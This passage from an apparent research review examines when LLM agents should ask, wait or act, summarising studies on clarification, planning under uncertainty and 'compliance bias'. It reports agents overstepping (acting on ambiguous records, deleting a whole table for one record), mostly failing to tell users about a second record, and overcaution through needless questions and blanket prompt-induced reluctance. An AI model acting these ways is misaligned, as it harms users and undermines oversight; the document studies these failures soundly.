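In a small test of reversibility in the same study, Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that the action could be undone and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often, which is reasonable when a mistake does less harm. But an undo tool is of little use if nobody knows about the mistake, and of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs.

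### When a question is unnecessary

An agent that asks about every uncertainty wastes the user's time, and some uncertainties don't affect what it should do. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group choosing an apartment when one person's preference is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the agent should choose it without asking.

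Their rule begins by listing the acceptable actions for each preference the user might have:

- If some action is on every list, take it.
- If every list contains at least one action but no action is on all of them, ask the question that would decide the matter.
- If the request is impossible, for example because no apartment fits the budget, propose the cheapest permitted change that makes it possible.

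The first case resembles the third door, which an observer can open without knowing the goal because it leads to both rooms. But the rule ignores how likely each preference is and how much value is lost by asking. Suppose an observer has the key and puts the probability that the goal is room A at 0.988. The rule would still require it to ask, because opening door A isn't acceptable to a person who wants B, even though asking would be worth 8 and opening the door 9.63. The rule suits requests where the agent has no basis for thinking one preference more likely than another.

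Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. As in AgentAbstain, the problems came in pairs, and only one problem in each pair required a question or a changed constraint. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of problems and got both problems right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it should have just acted. Claude 5 Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on such problems.

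These models therefore tended to ask too much, whereas most agents in AgentAbstain acted too readily. The settings were very different. Li and colleagues gave the models written problems without tools, and neither a needless question nor a wrong action had consequences. Some of the errors also came from the wording of the prompt. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra's success rate per pair rose from 76.7% to 98.3% when the researchers specified what an answer had to contain.

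### Telling a vague request from a hard task

An agent may be unsure because the request is vague or because the task is difficult, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents separate the two by rating, before each action, both their confidence in the action and how incomplete the request was. Agents asked for clarification if the incompleteness rating, which ran from 0 to 1, reached 0.5.

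Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks and removed important details from half of the requests. On the household tasks, the separate ratings improved a combined measure of missed and needless questions by 73% over a single confidence rating. But the models still made different mistakes:

| Household tasks | Incomplete requests it asked about | Questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
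| GPT-5.1 | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 93% | 59% |

On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests. The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the task and the method. A confidence threshold gives little protection when confidence is this inflated, so a designer would first have to correct the confidence ratings against past results.

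### Planning on unverified assumptions

An agent can also commit by making a long plan that relies on facts it hasn't checked. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning in simulated buildings whose layout the agent couldn't see. A conservative agent planned only as far as it had observed, then looked again. An aggressive agent guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and changed the plan when an action failed.

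The experiments used 100 problems in which an agent had to find a coin among nine rooms, and 100 household problems in which it had to move an object. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, though the main household tests left out Gemini. Conservative and aggressive agents solved about the same share of problems. The conservative agents usually had far fewer failed attempts but made more calls to the language model. With accurate statistics about the layout of the rooms, the aggressive agents made about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without statistics, they made only slightly fewer calls and failed much more often. In one version of the household task, where the model wrote a formal description for a separate planning program, the conservative agents failed more often than the aggressive ones.

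The agents treated the statistics almost as facts. If each of four connections between rooms is present 83% of the time, independently of the others, a plan that relies on all four will work only 47% of the time, although each assumption looks fairly safe. Huang and colleagues gave the agents only accurate statistics, so the experiment doesn't show how much inaccurate ones would mislead them.

A failed action in these buildings changed nothing, and the agent could try again. In one of the compromises that Huang and colleagues tested, the agent starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a certain number of failures. That can work well when failures do little harm, but an agent with a single-use key would have to start conservatively.

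### The first sign and sufficient evidence

An agent that guides someone through a physical task has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, studied recordings of human instructors who watched a learner through a head-mounted camera. For each piece of unprompted advice, they marked the first sign that the learner might need help, the moment when there was enough evidence, and the last moment when the advice was still useful.

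Advice gets the highest score, 1, if it comes as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Between the first sign and that moment, the score is

1 − 0.7 × (time left until the evidence is sufficient / time between the first sign and sufficient evidence)²

Advice at the first sign scores 0.3, and advice halfway through scores 0.825. Once the evidence is sufficient, the score falls slowly, then faster, and reaches zero when the advice is no longer useful. The researchers fitted this curve to ratings by three people, who judged 79 remarks at six possible times each.

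In the key example, the first sign is a single step towards a door, and the evidence is sufficient once the lead reaches two. An early remark usually does little harm, because the learner can ignore it. If an action can't be undone, acting at the first sign could earn a negative score.

AI systems did very badly on this measure. On two sets of recordings, no system averaged above 0.07 for unprompted advice, while the human instructors averaged 0.92 and 0.88. The comparison favours the humans because the researchers used the instructors' own remarks to work out the right times to give advice, but that can't explain so large a gap.

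To find the cause, the researchers made two of the systems speak at the right moments and stay silent otherwise. Gemini 3.8 Live's score rose from 0.063 to 0.259, and to 0.354 when they also told it what had just happened in the task. Poor timing was therefore a large part of the problem, but the systems also often misunderstood what they were watching.

One version of the researchers' own agent spoke unprompted about 15 times a minute instead of 1.3. This raised its score for unprompted advice from 0.046 to 0.119 on one set of recordings, but only 2% of those remarks were both correct and well timed.

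### Tests that reward agents for carrying on

Many agents may act too soon because their developers reward them for finishing tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this "compliance bias". They point out that common tests check only the final result. In one database test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. In some web tests, an agent that declines to act gets the same score, zero, as one that leaks a user's credit card number.

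In the key example, if opening the wrong door scored 0 instead of −20, the best policy would be to act after a single step. An agent trained on that score would earn only 1.5 with the real payoffs, instead of 3.8.

The same paper describes failures that fit this pattern. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, lists as a known failure type an agent that deletes an entire database table when a user asks it to "get rid of" one record. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite an analysis by Rabanser and colleagues of three prominent failures of deployed agents. In each case, internal assessments had found the agent capable, but it failed because it went ahead when a necessary condition wasn't met.

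The proposed remedy is a separate check that runs before each tool call. It blocks the call if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or if nobody has approved a major step. The agent then asks the user, makes one limited check, or hands the decision to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, such checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and the agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where the action was authorised.

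Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent would do harm. Suppose a check blocks 90% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones, and the payoffs are the same as for the key. The check then raises the average score if more than 10% of the agent's intended actions are harmful.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. To guard against misunderstood goals, the October 2025 version tells a model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). The spec also tells the model to control side effects, in case it understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

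OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a claim that a full folder is empty (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). A larger revision followed on October 29. The announcement, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization among five central values and mentions revised guidance on controlling and communicating side effects.

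In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favors good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures, partly so that the model can find the best action in situations that rules don't anticipate. This approach is closer to weighing expected value case by case, while an instruction to control side effects works more like a mild conservative rule.

Written instructions change agents' behaviour, but not always selectively. In the reservation experiment, a line in the prompt limited agents to what the user's words authorised. When the search reported two matches, this line cut the share of earlier agents' runs that ended in action from 54% to 9%. It also made most of these agents much less likely to act when there was only one match. When the search showed only the first match, the line reduced action about equally whether there was one match or two. Relying on the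 model's judgement avoids this blanket caution, but it works only if the model detects the doubt and gives it enough weight.

### Why agents act too soon

Poor inference explains some of the failures. The systems in FLUID often misunderstood what the learner was doing, and GPT-5.1 missed most of Matsnev's incomplete shopping requests. But poor inference doesn't explain most of the failures with tools. In AgentAbstain, when the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason. Most of the earlier agents in the reservation experiment could also report that a second record existed.

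Those agents had the relevant information but didn't treat it as a reason to look further or ask. This is best described as undervaluing the wait, especially since a single search would have shown them the second record. The way developers score agents is a plausible cause, although none of these experiments changed an agent's training to test this. The results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that more reasoning can correct the fault without making an agent generally reluctant to act.

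The newest models seem to have largely overcome this weakness when a tool reveals the doubt. Their remaining failures in the retail test came mainly from a search that hid the second customer, which is a fault in the tool rather than the models' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's needless questions could mean that it overvalues asking or that it failed to find an action that suited every preference. The second explanation fits its weaker results on allocation and matching, where such an action can be hard to find.

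There is less evidence on whether agents notice that an action is irreversible. Agents in AgentAbstain were no more careful when a task involved changing something, which suggests that they either overlooked the difference or gave it too little weight. But some earlier agents acted more readily when Zhao and colleagues told them that the action could be undone, so they can respond to reversibility when the tool includes that information. In real use, agents often have to work out for themselves whether an action can be undone, and few tests measure this. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robots and found only five that explicitly test whether an agent can predict the effects of its actions.

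A better test would keep the request and the evidence the same and vary only the harm a mistake does and whether the agent can undo it. An agent that noticed that an action was irreversible and gave that enough weight would ask before acting more often as the harm increased, as the observer at the single door should. An agent that noticed but gave it too little weight would still go ahead, even though it would describe the action as permanent if questioned.
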